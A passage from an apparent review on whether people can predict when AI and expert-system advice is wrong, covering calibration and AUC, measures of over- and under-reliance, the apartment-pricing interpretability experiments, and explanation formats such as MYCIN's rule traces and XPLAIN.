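The game gave immediate feedback on objects with only a few features, and most operators work under harder conditions. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so it is unclear how far the result extends. Still, Bansal and colleagues reasonably recommend that a developer choosing between two models sometimes prefer the slightly less accurate one, if its errors are regular enough for people to anticipate.

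### Predicting the output and predicting whether it is right

A doctor using the hospital program from the example above may be able to predict its output because she has noticed that it flags everyone over 80 who has been admitted twice before. She may also be able to predict whether that output is correct for the patient in front of her. She may trust the program in general because she has read that it is right 80% of the time, and she may trust it on this case, meaning that she acts on what it says. She can do some of these without the others, so an experiment that measures one may reveal little about the rest.

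Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate predicting a system's output from predicting whether that output is correct. Their paper, *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguishes three things a person might understand. The task boundary assigns the true answer to each case, and the model boundary assigns the system's answer. Model error is the set of cases where the two answers differ, which Bansal and colleagues' error boundary also marks. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of whether explanations improve people's understanding of a model, and could sort every measure of understanding into these three categories.

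Many of the studies tested knowledge of the model boundary by asking participants to guess the model's answer, to work out how it would change if a feature changed, or to pick the feature that influenced it most. Someone can do all this perfectly and still know nothing about the model's errors. Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who reads no human language and is shown how a program sorts texts by topic. If the program highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the program labels texts containing this string as sport, but it still can't tell whether a given text is about sport.

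They prove this as a theorem: once a person can see the model's answer, an explanation computed from the model alone adds no information about whether the answer is right, unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. Even the alien could use a confidence score if it matched how often the program is right, so that, for example, the program was right in half of the cases marked 50%. But checking that match requires the true answers, so the information does not come from the model alone and the theorem still holds. Chen and colleagues recommend deliberately adding such information, for instance by reporting how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular word.

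To show that people's own knowledge affects how they use explanations, researchers asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a model's prediction, and which of the two features had influenced the prediction more. The 106 participants who saw the features labelled only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels. Among the 70 people who believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more, agreement was 91% when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 84% when the same predictions came with an explanation that violated them. However, the researchers measured agreement with the model, and agreeing less when an explanation seems odd helps only if the person's beliefs about the task are sound.

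Studies of model error have a further difficulty when the system gives a yes-or-no answer, because anyone who knows whether that answer is right also knows the true answer. If people become more accurate with a new interface, they may have learned when the system fails or how to do the task. Bansal and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making the task impossible to learn, but most experiments use tasks that people can partly do themselves, just as most operators can partly do theirs.

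General trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that these ratings do not show whether people rely on a system at the right times. People may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and use it anyway because they have no alternative.

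Acting on advice in a particular case also differs from believing it is correct, because the decision depends on what is at stake. A player who thinks Marvin is 75% likely to be right should press the compute button, because accepting the advice is the better choice only above 80%. An operator who has the same belief about a system, but whose own answer would have only a 50% chance of being right, should accept the advice.

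### Transparency and metatransparency

Fischhoff had drawn a related distinction between transparency, which helps people see what a system is doing, and metatransparency, which helps them see its imperfections. He thought the two might, in principle, be quite independent.

Two examples support his view. Davis removed a rule from MYCIN, and the resulting version was about as transparent as a program can be. A doctor who did not already know the organism could have read the rules and predicted the program's answer exactly without suspecting that the answer was wrong.

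Suppose a sealed gas sensor always reads too low when its temperature is below 5°C. A label on the housing gives this limit, and the display shows the temperature. An operator who has no idea how the sensor works can still predict its errors perfectly. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the error boundary has a single condition and no stochasticity. The operator needs both the label and the temperature reading. Without the reading, the operator would know the rule but not when it applied, and the errors would again seem random.

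Fischhoff went further and suggested that in practice transparency and metatransparency "might even vary inversely". His example was a summary of a system's current state, which makes the system easier to grasp but hides the raw observations that would show how reliable the summary is. Suppose three thermometers in a tank read 70°, 71° and 30°. An operator who saw all three readings would notice at once that one thermometer had probably failed, but a display showing only their average, 57°, would be easy to read and hide the problem.

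He offered this as a possibility and had no experiment to support it. The thermometer example also suggests that designers can often avoid the conflict by showing the average with a warning when the readings disagree. The conflict is harder to avoid when nobody designed the cues. Operators learn a machine's quirks over time, and Fischhoff warned that any refinement can disrupt the fine details of behaviour they use to judge its reliability. He thought that operators might sometimes be better off with a system that is harder to read but whose quirks they understand better.

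Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that language models present fabricated material in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Hesitation or clumsy wording may reveal a human writer's weak grasp of a subject, but a model's answer may be easy to understand and show neither sign, even when it is wrong.

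### Calibration and discrimination

The most direct way to find out whether operators can predict correctness is to ask them, case by case, how likely the system is to be right. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two operators, Anna and Ben, give their estimates before learning the true answers. Anna says 80% every time. Ben says 95% for 80 of the cases, and the system is right in 76 of them. He says 20% for the other 20, and the system is right in 4 of them.

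Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that when they say 80%, 95% or 20%, the system is right that often. But Anna's estimates can't help her decide which advice to reject, because she knows only how often the system errs. Ben also has a good idea of when it errs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction about a model's confidence in its own answers, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

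The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

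For Ben, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair one of the system's right answers with one of its wrong ones:

- In 76 × 16 = 1,216 pairs, he is more confident in the right answer.
- In 76 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 368 pairs, he is equally confident in both.
- In 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, he is more confident in the wrong answer.

His AUC is therefore (1,216 + 184)/1,600 = 0.875. Anna's is 0.5 because all her pairs are ties. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of wrong answers an operator would reject against the share of right answers they would also reject.

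If each question has only two possible answers, Ben can reverse the system's answer in the 20 cases he doubts. He loses 4 right answers and gains 16, which raises the total from 80 to 92. Anna can do no better than pick 20 cases at random, and reversing those would on average lose 16 right answers and gain 4.

AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. If Ben said 99% instead of 95% and 90% instead of 20%, his AUC would still be 0.875, but he would be badly overconfident and might never override the system. Someone could correct this fairly easily by telling him that the system is right only a fifth of the time when he says 90%, but this kind of correction would not help Anna.

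*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows the same thing in a real system. GPT-4.1, a language model, made 554 placements in a collaborative task with an average confidence of 97%, but only 53% were correct. The researchers then rescaled the confidence values, which lowered the average to 53% and removed the overconfidence. The AUC was 0.644 before rescaling and 0.623 after, a difference well within chance, so the confidence values were still not much use for finding the errors.

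A system with a respectable AUC may still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71, about the average in the literature it reviews, and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct ones. The systems in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) did better, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.96.

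Nor does an AUC alone determine how well an operator will do. Ben doubts 80% of the system's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Another operator, Carla, doubts 95% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. With only two levels of confidence, the AUC is

½ (1 + share of wrong answers doubted − share of right answers doubted),

so hers is also 0.875. But if Carla reverses every answer she doubts, she gains 19 and loses 16, for a total of 83 compared with Ben's 92. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones here, so doubting too many of them is expensive. The AUC depends on the difference between the two shares, whereas the override condition depends on their ratio.

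### Measuring what operators do

Few working operators state how likely each piece of advice is to be correct, and their actions may not match what they say. Most experiments therefore measure behaviour. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer, saw the system's advice, and then gave a final answer.

A made-up case shows how the common measures differ. A system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person's first answers are right on 60, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 8. Only the system is right on 32, and only the person is right on 12, so they disagree on 44. Suppose three people are in this position. The first adopts the system's answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random. The second adopts it just as often but is selective, adopting it in 20 of the 32 cases where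 it is right and only 2 of the 12 where it is wrong. The third always adopts it.

| Measure | What it counts | Random | Selective | Always adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the system's | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | Disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | Final answers that are right | 70% | 78% | 80% |
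| Over-reliance | Wrong advice that the final answer follows | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice that the final answer rejects | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers given up for right advice | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 50% | 83% | 0% |

Agreement and switch fractions are identical for the random and the selective person, because these measures ignore whether the advice was right. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024) points out that switching measures how often people defer to a system, not what they think of it. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first says 40, hears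 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75. This measure also ignores whether the advice was right, so the weight would still be 0.75 if the true value were 35.

Final accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 studies. It is what an employer cares about, but in the table it is highest for the person who never judges the advice. An interface that only persuaded everyone to follow a good system would score well on it.

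Over-reliance, which 13 studies measured, distinguishes the random person from the selective one, but it includes the 8 cases in which the person had already made the same mistake and the system only confirmed it. Researchers also define over-reliance differently. One definition listed by Raees and Papangelis counts only the cases in which people gave up a right first answer for wrong advice, as a share of all disagreements. By that definition, the random person's over-reliance is 6/44, or 14%, instead of 70%, so two studies could report figures that far apart for identical behaviour.

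Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance avoid these problems by using only the cases where exactly one of the two answers is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats them as the two dimensions of appropriate reliance. In the override condition, relative self-reliance is *q* and relative AI reliance is 1 − *r*. They have to be read together, because a person who always adopts the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. If people switch without regard to whether the advice is right, the two percentages add up to about 100. A sum above 100 is evidence that they can tell right advice from wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the figures were 34% and 80%, a sum of 114.

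That sum is low, and the individual figures also show that people mostly kept their own answers. Berger and colleagues separate these two faults with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. They found that people did not distinguish right advice from wrong well enough and also took too little advice overall. The two faults need different remedies, because a persuasive display might increase how much advice people take without making them better at choosing which advice to take.

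This pair of measures ignores the 8 cases where the person and the system make the same mistake, although an operator who became suspicious of such an answer and checked it again would be doing what an overseer should. Raees and Papangelis describe a third scheme that labels every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, including these cases, but only two of the 22 studies used it. The two measures also require people to answer before they see the advice, and someone who has committed to an answer may be more reluctant to follow the advice than an operator who sees it straight away, as many do at work. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested laypeople or crowd workers, who may judge advice less well than people who know the field.

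### When the advice is a conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues explain that these measures are even harder to apply to language models. An answer several paragraphs long can be partly right, and a user may accept its general direction while doubting one of its facts. In a long exchange, the user may have no independent first answer to compare with, because the model has influenced how they see the problem from the start.

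Among the replacements they suggest is comparing a user's draft with the final text to see how much of the model's wording survived. Like the switch fraction, this measures how much people took but not whether they took the right parts. Another is judging reliance by its outcome, so that it counts as over-reliance when someone relies on the model and does not achieve their goal. That makes sense where no single answer is correct, but it confuses bad judgement with bad luck, as when someone follows advice that is 90% likely to be right and it turns out to be wrong. Fischhoff's chapter explains that decision theory evaluates a choice by how well it used what was known at the time, since some good choices turn out badly.

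Two of their other proposals come closer to measuring whether people can predict correctness. One is to record whether users check what the model says, for example by opening its sources. Because checking takes time, a user who checks the doubtful claims and skips the safe ones is showing an understanding of where the model errs. The other is to plant errors in the model's answers and plot how often people rely on an answer against how often such answers are correct. Researchers then know which answers are wrong, which they rarely do in ordinary use of a language model. Planted errors are informative only if they resemble the model's real mistakes, because a user who catches a clumsy planted error may still miss a real one.

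## Comprehensibility: whether an understandable system is easier to catch in error

Fischhoff thought that people might see clearly what a system is doing without seeing its imperfections. Designers have more often hoped that an operator who understands how a system reasons can also tell when it will be wrong. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, treats these two abilities as parts of the same understanding. It says that an explanation may aim to persuade, but that persuasion should come only from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

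### What the claim assumes

Suppose a program advises gardeners whether to cover their plants at night, and its only rule is to cover them if the forecast low is below 3°C. Tonight's forecast low is 5°C, so the program advises leaving them uncovered. One gardener knows that her garden is often several degrees colder than the forecast because it lies in a hollow where cold air collects, so she covers her plants.

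To catch this error she has to understand the rule, apply it to tonight's forecast, and know enough about frost to see where the rule fails. Someone who has just moved to the village could apply the rule correctly and still lose his tomatoes because he doesn't know where it fails. If the program combined thirty measurements with different weights, an experienced gardener might understand the method but be unable to work out what it would advise tonight.

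People may also need different knowledge to doubt a device than to use it. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras examined why people operate a simple device better when they know how it works. He concluded that this knowledge helps by letting them infer the exact steps to take, and that the general principles behind the device are not important. But an operator may need those principles when the device fails, as with the hidden assumption behind Davis's carbon dioxide alarm.

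### Testing whether people understand a system

The usual test of comprehensibility is to ask people to guess what the system will do on a new case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, score such guesses by their simulation error,

|*m* − *u*ₘ|,

where *m* is the model's prediction and *u*ₘ is the person's guess at that prediction. If a model values an apartment at $1.1 million and someone expected it to say $900,000, the simulation error is $200,000. By this test, the lower a group's average error on new cases, the more comprehensible the model is to that group. A model may therefore be comprehensible to statisticians but not to estate agents.

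Someone who predicts a system's outputs with low error may still not understand its reasoning, because a person who has seen enough outputs can often guess the next one by analogy. Mueller and colleagues consider prediction tasks promising when combined with interviews, which could reveal a right guess made for the wrong reason. Prediction tasks also don't measure whether the output is correct, and neither does any test of how well people know the model boundary.

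*Pictorial and text editors for expert system rules*, a dissertation, used a wider set of tests. Participants worked with the rules of an expert system for a chemical system, using either a pictorial editor or a text editor. They then had to predict changes in the system's state, fill in the missing parts of incomplete rules and judge whether rules were correct, among other tasks. Those who had used the pictorial editor were faster when they had to combine knowledge or transfer it to something new, while those who had used the text editor were faster at sequential, repetitive work. A single score for comprehensibility would have hidden this difference. Of these tests, completing rules is the closest to the problem a reader of MYCIN faced after Davis had removed one of its rules.

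### Working with an expert system that reasons differently

Researchers in the 1980s cited *Cognitive Factors in User/Expert System Interaction* (1987), an experiment by Paul Lehner and D. A. Zirk, as evidence for the value of understanding a system. Participants solved problems with an expert system, and had to cooperate with it because neither had all the data. According to Tolcott and colleagues, a team that included Lehner, the experiment varied whether the person and the program used similar problem-solving procedures and how accurate the person's mental model of the program was. Some participants learned nothing about how the program worked. Others received instruction on inference networks, in which evidence supports intermediate conclusions that in turn support further ones, and saw a picture of such a network with a simple example of how it operated.

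People performed better with an accurate mental model of the program, whether or not their own procedure resembled the program's. Lehner and colleagues later wrote that even "a rudimentary understanding" of how an expert system works could improve performance dramatically. In *Human cognition and the expert system interface*, Rook and Donnell (1993) also concluded from experiments that users need a good mental model of the system's reasoning.

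More surprisingly, among participants who understood the program, those who used a different procedure from it did better than those who used the same one. This fits the earlier calculations with correlated errors, if partners who reason alike tend to make the same mistakes. A partner that reasons differently can supply what the other misses, but its conclusions are harder to interpret. Tolcott and colleagues infer that people and expert systems can complement each other in this way if the person understands the basis of the system's conclusions.

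The experiment may not show that understanding a program helps people catch its errors. Each partner held data that the other lacked, so participants who understood the program may have done better by combining the two sets of data more sensibly, without ever recognising a wrong answer. Lehner and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment to support their claim that an accurate mental model helps users tell when to ignore an aid. The participants were also not experts. They had learned a fairly simple task in a short training session and lacked the settled views that experts form over years of work on a problem.

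Experts may find it harder to accept a program that reasons differently from them. Tolcott and colleagues write that experts start from a goal and use a few simplified rules of thumb, whereas decision aids process large amounts of data to search for the best solution. They report that this mismatch had often led experts to reject the aids. Some researchers therefore wanted to reduce it. Neville Moray argued in 1987 that operators have simplified mental models of a system and that designers should base decision aids on these. In the same year, Roth, Bennett and Woods recommended that the machine show the user its current representation of the problem. Their advice is easier to reconcile with Lehner and Zirk's result than Moray's is, because a program can show its representation of a problem and still solve it differently from the user.

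### Eight Air Force specialists

Tolcott and colleagues then tested eight US Air Force specialists in choosing targets for air strikes. The specialists examined the output of a simulated program that ranked enemy airbases. The program estimated how many enemy flights an attack would prevent and divided this by the number of friendly flights it would need. The specialists had to pick from a list the factors that had given the top three bases their high rank on each of three days.

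Everyone was briefed on how the program worked, but only half the specialists received a one-page summary of its seven steps. Half the specialists saw maps and a separate description of each base, which suited the way specialists approached the problem. The others saw large tables organised the way the program used the data. The table below shows how many of the 86 factors each pair of specialists judged correctly.

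| | Displays suited to the specialists | Displays suited to the program |
|---|---|---|
| With the one-page summary | 47 | 64 |
| Without the summary | 46 | 50 |

Total scores were higher with the summary (111 to 96) and with the program's own tables (114 to 93). But each group had only two people, and individual scores ranged from 17 to 37 out of 43, so neither difference was statistically significant. The specialists also had to explain advice rather than judge whether it was wrong.

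The list included a factor that could never contribute to a high rank, whichever bases the program chose, because of how its calculation worked. The researchers had not meant it to mislead anyone and noticed the problem only after scoring the answers. Nearly everyone misjudged it. Comparing the totals with and without this factor shows that specialists who had the summary judged it correctly 6 times out of 36, compared with 10 out of 36 for those who did not. The summary set out the calculation step by step, but apparently that was not enough for people to work out its consequences.

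### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, which measured understanding and error correction separately. Over four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

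The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model based on two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one based on eight. Half of each group could see the number by which the model multiplied each feature, and the other half saw only its prediction. Another group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

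Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments were unusual. One, a real apartment, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they added $700,000 for the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms. Anyone who could see the models' workings had the information needed to doubt that figure.

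As expected, people who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its outputs, which by the usual test made it the most comprehensible of the four versions. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature model with hidden workings, even though participants would on average have done better by adopting the model's estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a model's workings corrected its overestimate less than people who could not.

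The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. All four groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, although those who saw the model's workings made worse estimates of the actual price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, closely reproduced the main findings, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

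The participants probably knew enough about property to recognise the mistake, because those without a model gave lower estimates for both unusual apartments than those with one, and their estimates for the real apartment were closer to its actual price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who saw the model's figure anchored on it, meaning they started from that number and adjusted it too little. Seeing how the model had calculated the number did not prevent this.

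The original claim therefore needs another assumption. An operator who understands the procedure, can apply it and knows the subject must also notice when that knowledge matters. The gardener catches the program's error only if she thinks about the hollow before she goes to bed.

### Why visible workings might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that people who saw the model's workings had too much to look at and so overlooked the apartment's strange layout. Results from the group shown the workings of the eight-feature model give this some support. In both experiments, this group strayed furthest from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, made the largest errors in price and was the worst at predicting the model's output. They had every number needed to calculate that output exactly, yet predicted it less accurately than people who saw no workings, so a fully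 transparent system can be less comprehensible than a black box. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in two separate samples.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly by showing some participants a message that pointed out an apartment's unusual configuration. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings were again less likely than others to correct its large mistakes. The message essentially eliminated this difference, as we would expect if people had been failing to notice the layout. But even with the message, seeing the workings did not make people clearly better at correcting the model.

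Another possibility, which the researchers recognised before the first experiment, is that people might be persuaded to follow a model more if they understand how it reaches its predictions. Participants in that experiment reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly, but people who saw the workings still corrected the three-bathroom prediction less. This counts against persuasion as the main cause but does not rule it out, because the confidence ratings compared here were for the ordinary apartments.

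The third experiment suggests a way to reduce the problem. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned about the model, then revised their estimates. Those who saw a model's workings were better at correcting its mistakes than people in the first two experiments. The researchers suggest that seeing each apartment early, without other details, helped people notice the unusual ones. This is plausible, but two other changes could also have contributed: the unusual apartments appeared at random among the others instead of at the end, and people had three practice apartments instead of ten.

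This may also explain why Lehner and Zirk's participants benefited from understanding their program. They had data that the program did not, so they could not leave the whole problem to it. The Air Force specialists, too, typically worked out their own solutions and then questioned the program's. Understanding a system may be more useful to people who are already thinking about the case than to those who begin with the system's answer.

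The apartment experiments used laypeople and one simple kind of model, and the evidence that showing a model's workings does harm rests largely on how people priced one invented apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. An experienced estate agent might have noticed that odd combination immediately. The results show that people can become better at predicting a model without becoming better at correcting it, but they do not show that readable workings generally make people worse at catching errors.

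### The dispute over readable models

Developers can make a trained model understandable by adding explanations to a complex one or by building one simple enough to read. In a 2019 article cited in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An interpretable model might be a points system short enough to memorise, or a sum that shows how much each feature contributes. Its main attraction over an explained black box is that people see the workings that produce the answer.

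Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones. Lehner and Adelman (1990), in *Behavioural decision theory and it's implication for knowledge engineering*, review an older finding that a simple weighted sum built to imitate an expert's judgements usually performs better than the expert, even if it gives every factor the same weight. They quote the explanation that experts are much better at choosing relevant information than at combining it. In one experiment on forecasting hail, a weighted sum also did as well as an expert system.

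These comparisons are with human experts and early expert systems, on tasks where someone had already reduced each case to a few measurements. They give a developer good reason to try a readable model first on that kind of task, but they don't show that such a model could match a large trained model at interpreting photographs or free text.

Even if making a model readable doesn't reduce its accuracy, readers still need some way to recognise its errors. According to Chen and colleagues, people may notice that the model relies on an irrelevant feature or uses a relevant one in the wrong way. For example, a model that predicts reoffending might treat more education as a sign of higher risk. Someone who believes that education lowers the risk has a reason to distrust predictions that depend on education, even if they could not predict who will reoffend.

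Reading the model is most likely to help people catch errors when they cannot solve the problem reliably but know some facts that a correct solution must be consistent with. On a task such as sorting articles by topic, people already know the right answer when they see the article, so they can check the output without knowing how the model reached it. People who know nothing about a subject cannot judge the output or the reasoning.

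Those facts can also mislead them. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and gives weight to the word "Chicago". The word was informative because the fake reviews in that collection were written for Chicago hotels by people hired online, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention specific details such as the street. But a city's name seems to have nothing to do with honesty, so a sensible reader might have rejected predictions based on it and overridden good advice.

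Much of the disagreement comes from each side's assumptions. Those who favour readable models object that nobody can follow the procedure inside a black box. The apartment experiments do not refute this objection, since people who could see a two-feature model did learn to predict it. But the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that people who understand a model and know the subject will use both kinds of knowledge to recognise the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues question the more basic assumption that people know enough about the subject.

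Whether these assumptions hold depends on who is examining the model. Before a model goes into use, a developer or specialist can study it without time pressure and compare its predictions with the true answers. Such a reviewer could ask whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth $350,000, and change the model if it isn't. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the success of explanations in debugging to developers already knowing the right answers. An operator sees the same model one case at a time, often with its answer already on the screen and no true answer to compare it with.

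When models are similarly accurate, this is a good reason to choose the readable one, because reviewers can find and correct faults that would otherwise reach the operator. It gives little reason to show operators all the model's workings and expect them to catch the remaining faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend that designers test such displays on users instead of trusting their intuition. Those tests have to include cases that the model gets badly wrong. If the study had used only ordinary apartments, the two-feature model with visible workings would have looked like a success, since people predicted its output better than that of any other version and priced the apartments about as well as they did with the others.

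## Explanation formats and what each reveals about errors

A designer can explain an answer by showing all of a model's workings, printing the rules behind the conclusion, giving the reasons for those rules, highlighting the words that influenced the program most, or linking to a web page that supports the answer. Each format could help an operator notice certain errors but leaves others hidden.

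### The rule trace

MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for finding bugs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule the program was working on. The team then realised that an English translation would also show doctors why the program had asked them a question. Davis turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW.

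Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a session that uses both. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program replies that this will help to determine the organism's category. It lists three facts as already established (the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative) and displays Rule 37, which in plain words runs:

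> IF those three facts hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
> THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

A second WHY takes the doctor one step up the chain, to why the program needs the category. HOW goes down the chain. When the doctor asks how the program concluded that the organism is facultative, it prints that Rule 27 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When the doctor asks how it got the result of the Gram stain, it prints "You said so", with the number of the question.

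Both answers to HOW could expose an error. A doctor who had mistyped the stain result could find the mistake, and one who thought the organism might be anaerobic would learn that the program had based its conclusion on incomplete evidence. A doctor who typed only WHY would not learn that the evidence was incomplete, because the first display listed the uncertain fact in the same way as the other two.

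A trace cannot display a rule that nobody wrote, so it would not have revealed the gap that Davis left in MYCIN. It also omits the reasons for the rules it does display. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason, which the rule omits, is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can deliberately break the rule for a child whose infection might be fatal, but the trace doesn't show whether breaking it risks stained teeth or something much worse.

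Clancey also found that a trace could suggest a plan where there was none. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them. Someone who saw it check for bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis might reasonably infer that it ranked bacterial meningitis as more likely or more urgent, but the order had no medical meaning.

### Justifying the rules

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout tried to supply the missing reasons in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one. An older version of the program produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to several internal lists. This explanation mixed medical information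 with programming details and gave no reason for reducing the dose. Swartout compares such a program to someone who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advice program and kept a record of how it had done so. People gave XPLAIN a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model recorded causes and effects, for example that low potassium and too much digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. The domain principles were general instructions for using such facts. One was to check for any condition that adds to a drug's harmful effects and to give less of the drug if the patient has it. XPLAIN matched this principle to the facts about potassium and wrote a step that asks for the patient's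 potassium level and lowers the digitalis dose if that level is too low. A doctor who asked why the program needed the potassium level then saw the causal chain instead of a translation of the code.

Swartout hoped that explanations would help users discover when a system had gone beyond its expertise. His system, XPLAIN, accounted for three conditions that increase sensitivity to digitalis, but doctors knew of others, including a recent heart attack. A doctor who reads that the program lowers the dose because low potassium disturbs the heart's rhythm might ask whether it also accounts for the patient's recent heart attack, which has the same effect. A rule that gave no reason for lowering the dose would be less likely to prompt that question.

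The weakness of this method is that the justification and the advice come from the same domain model. If someone enters a false cause, XPLAIN will write a faulty step and then justify it with the same false cause. Separate justifications can also leave out how the steps combine. Swartout points out that the principle alone doesn't settle whether a patient with both low potassium and high calcium needs one dose reduction or two.

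People can also find a wrong reason satisfying. Clancey reports that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited this explanation, although the rule is sound. The story helps students remember the rule, but it could mislead anyone who used it to decide when the rule has exceptions.

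Swartout did not test whether doctors caught more errors with XPLAIN. He had earlier let medical students and fellows use the older program and recorded their questions. One user asked how it had calculated a target because the figure was lower than expected. That user already had a figure in mind, so the explanation would have helped them investigate an existing suspicion.

### Explanations fitted to the user

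A complete justification could go on almost indefinitely. Clancey notes that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, proposed that a system infer from the conversation what each user knows and leave that out of the explanation.

Their example is a program that advises a man on investing $10,000 from his savings account. When prompted for his yearly income, he enters his salary of $35,000, his wife's $15,000 and $5,000 from investments. The program infers from this that he knows what counts as income. When it later recommends growth stocks, its explanation can therefore omit how it worked out his need for income and focus on steps that may be new to him.

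This should bring an experienced user more quickly to the steps worth disputing. But someone who knows how to calculate an income may not know what figure the program reached. If a fault made the program drop the wife's salary and use $40,000 instead of $55,000, an explanation that skipped the calculation would hide the mistake from the person best placed to notice it. A safer design would leave out the method but still show the figure.

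Kass and Finin also want justifications to be convincing, and they recommend arguing from facts that the user already believes. MYCIN's developers gave persuasion as one reason for explaining its advice, since a doctor has to accept responsibility for acting on it. But the same techniques can make wrong advice more convincing. Their overall benefit depends on whether explanations of wrong advice are noticeably weaker than explanations of right advice, which these early papers did not measure.

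### Feature importance

Learned classifiers have no rules to print, so designers began to show which parts of a case most influenced the output. For a loan application, this might be a list of features with a bar beside each showing its influence. For a text, it is usually highlighted words, and for a photograph, a heat map of the most influential regions.

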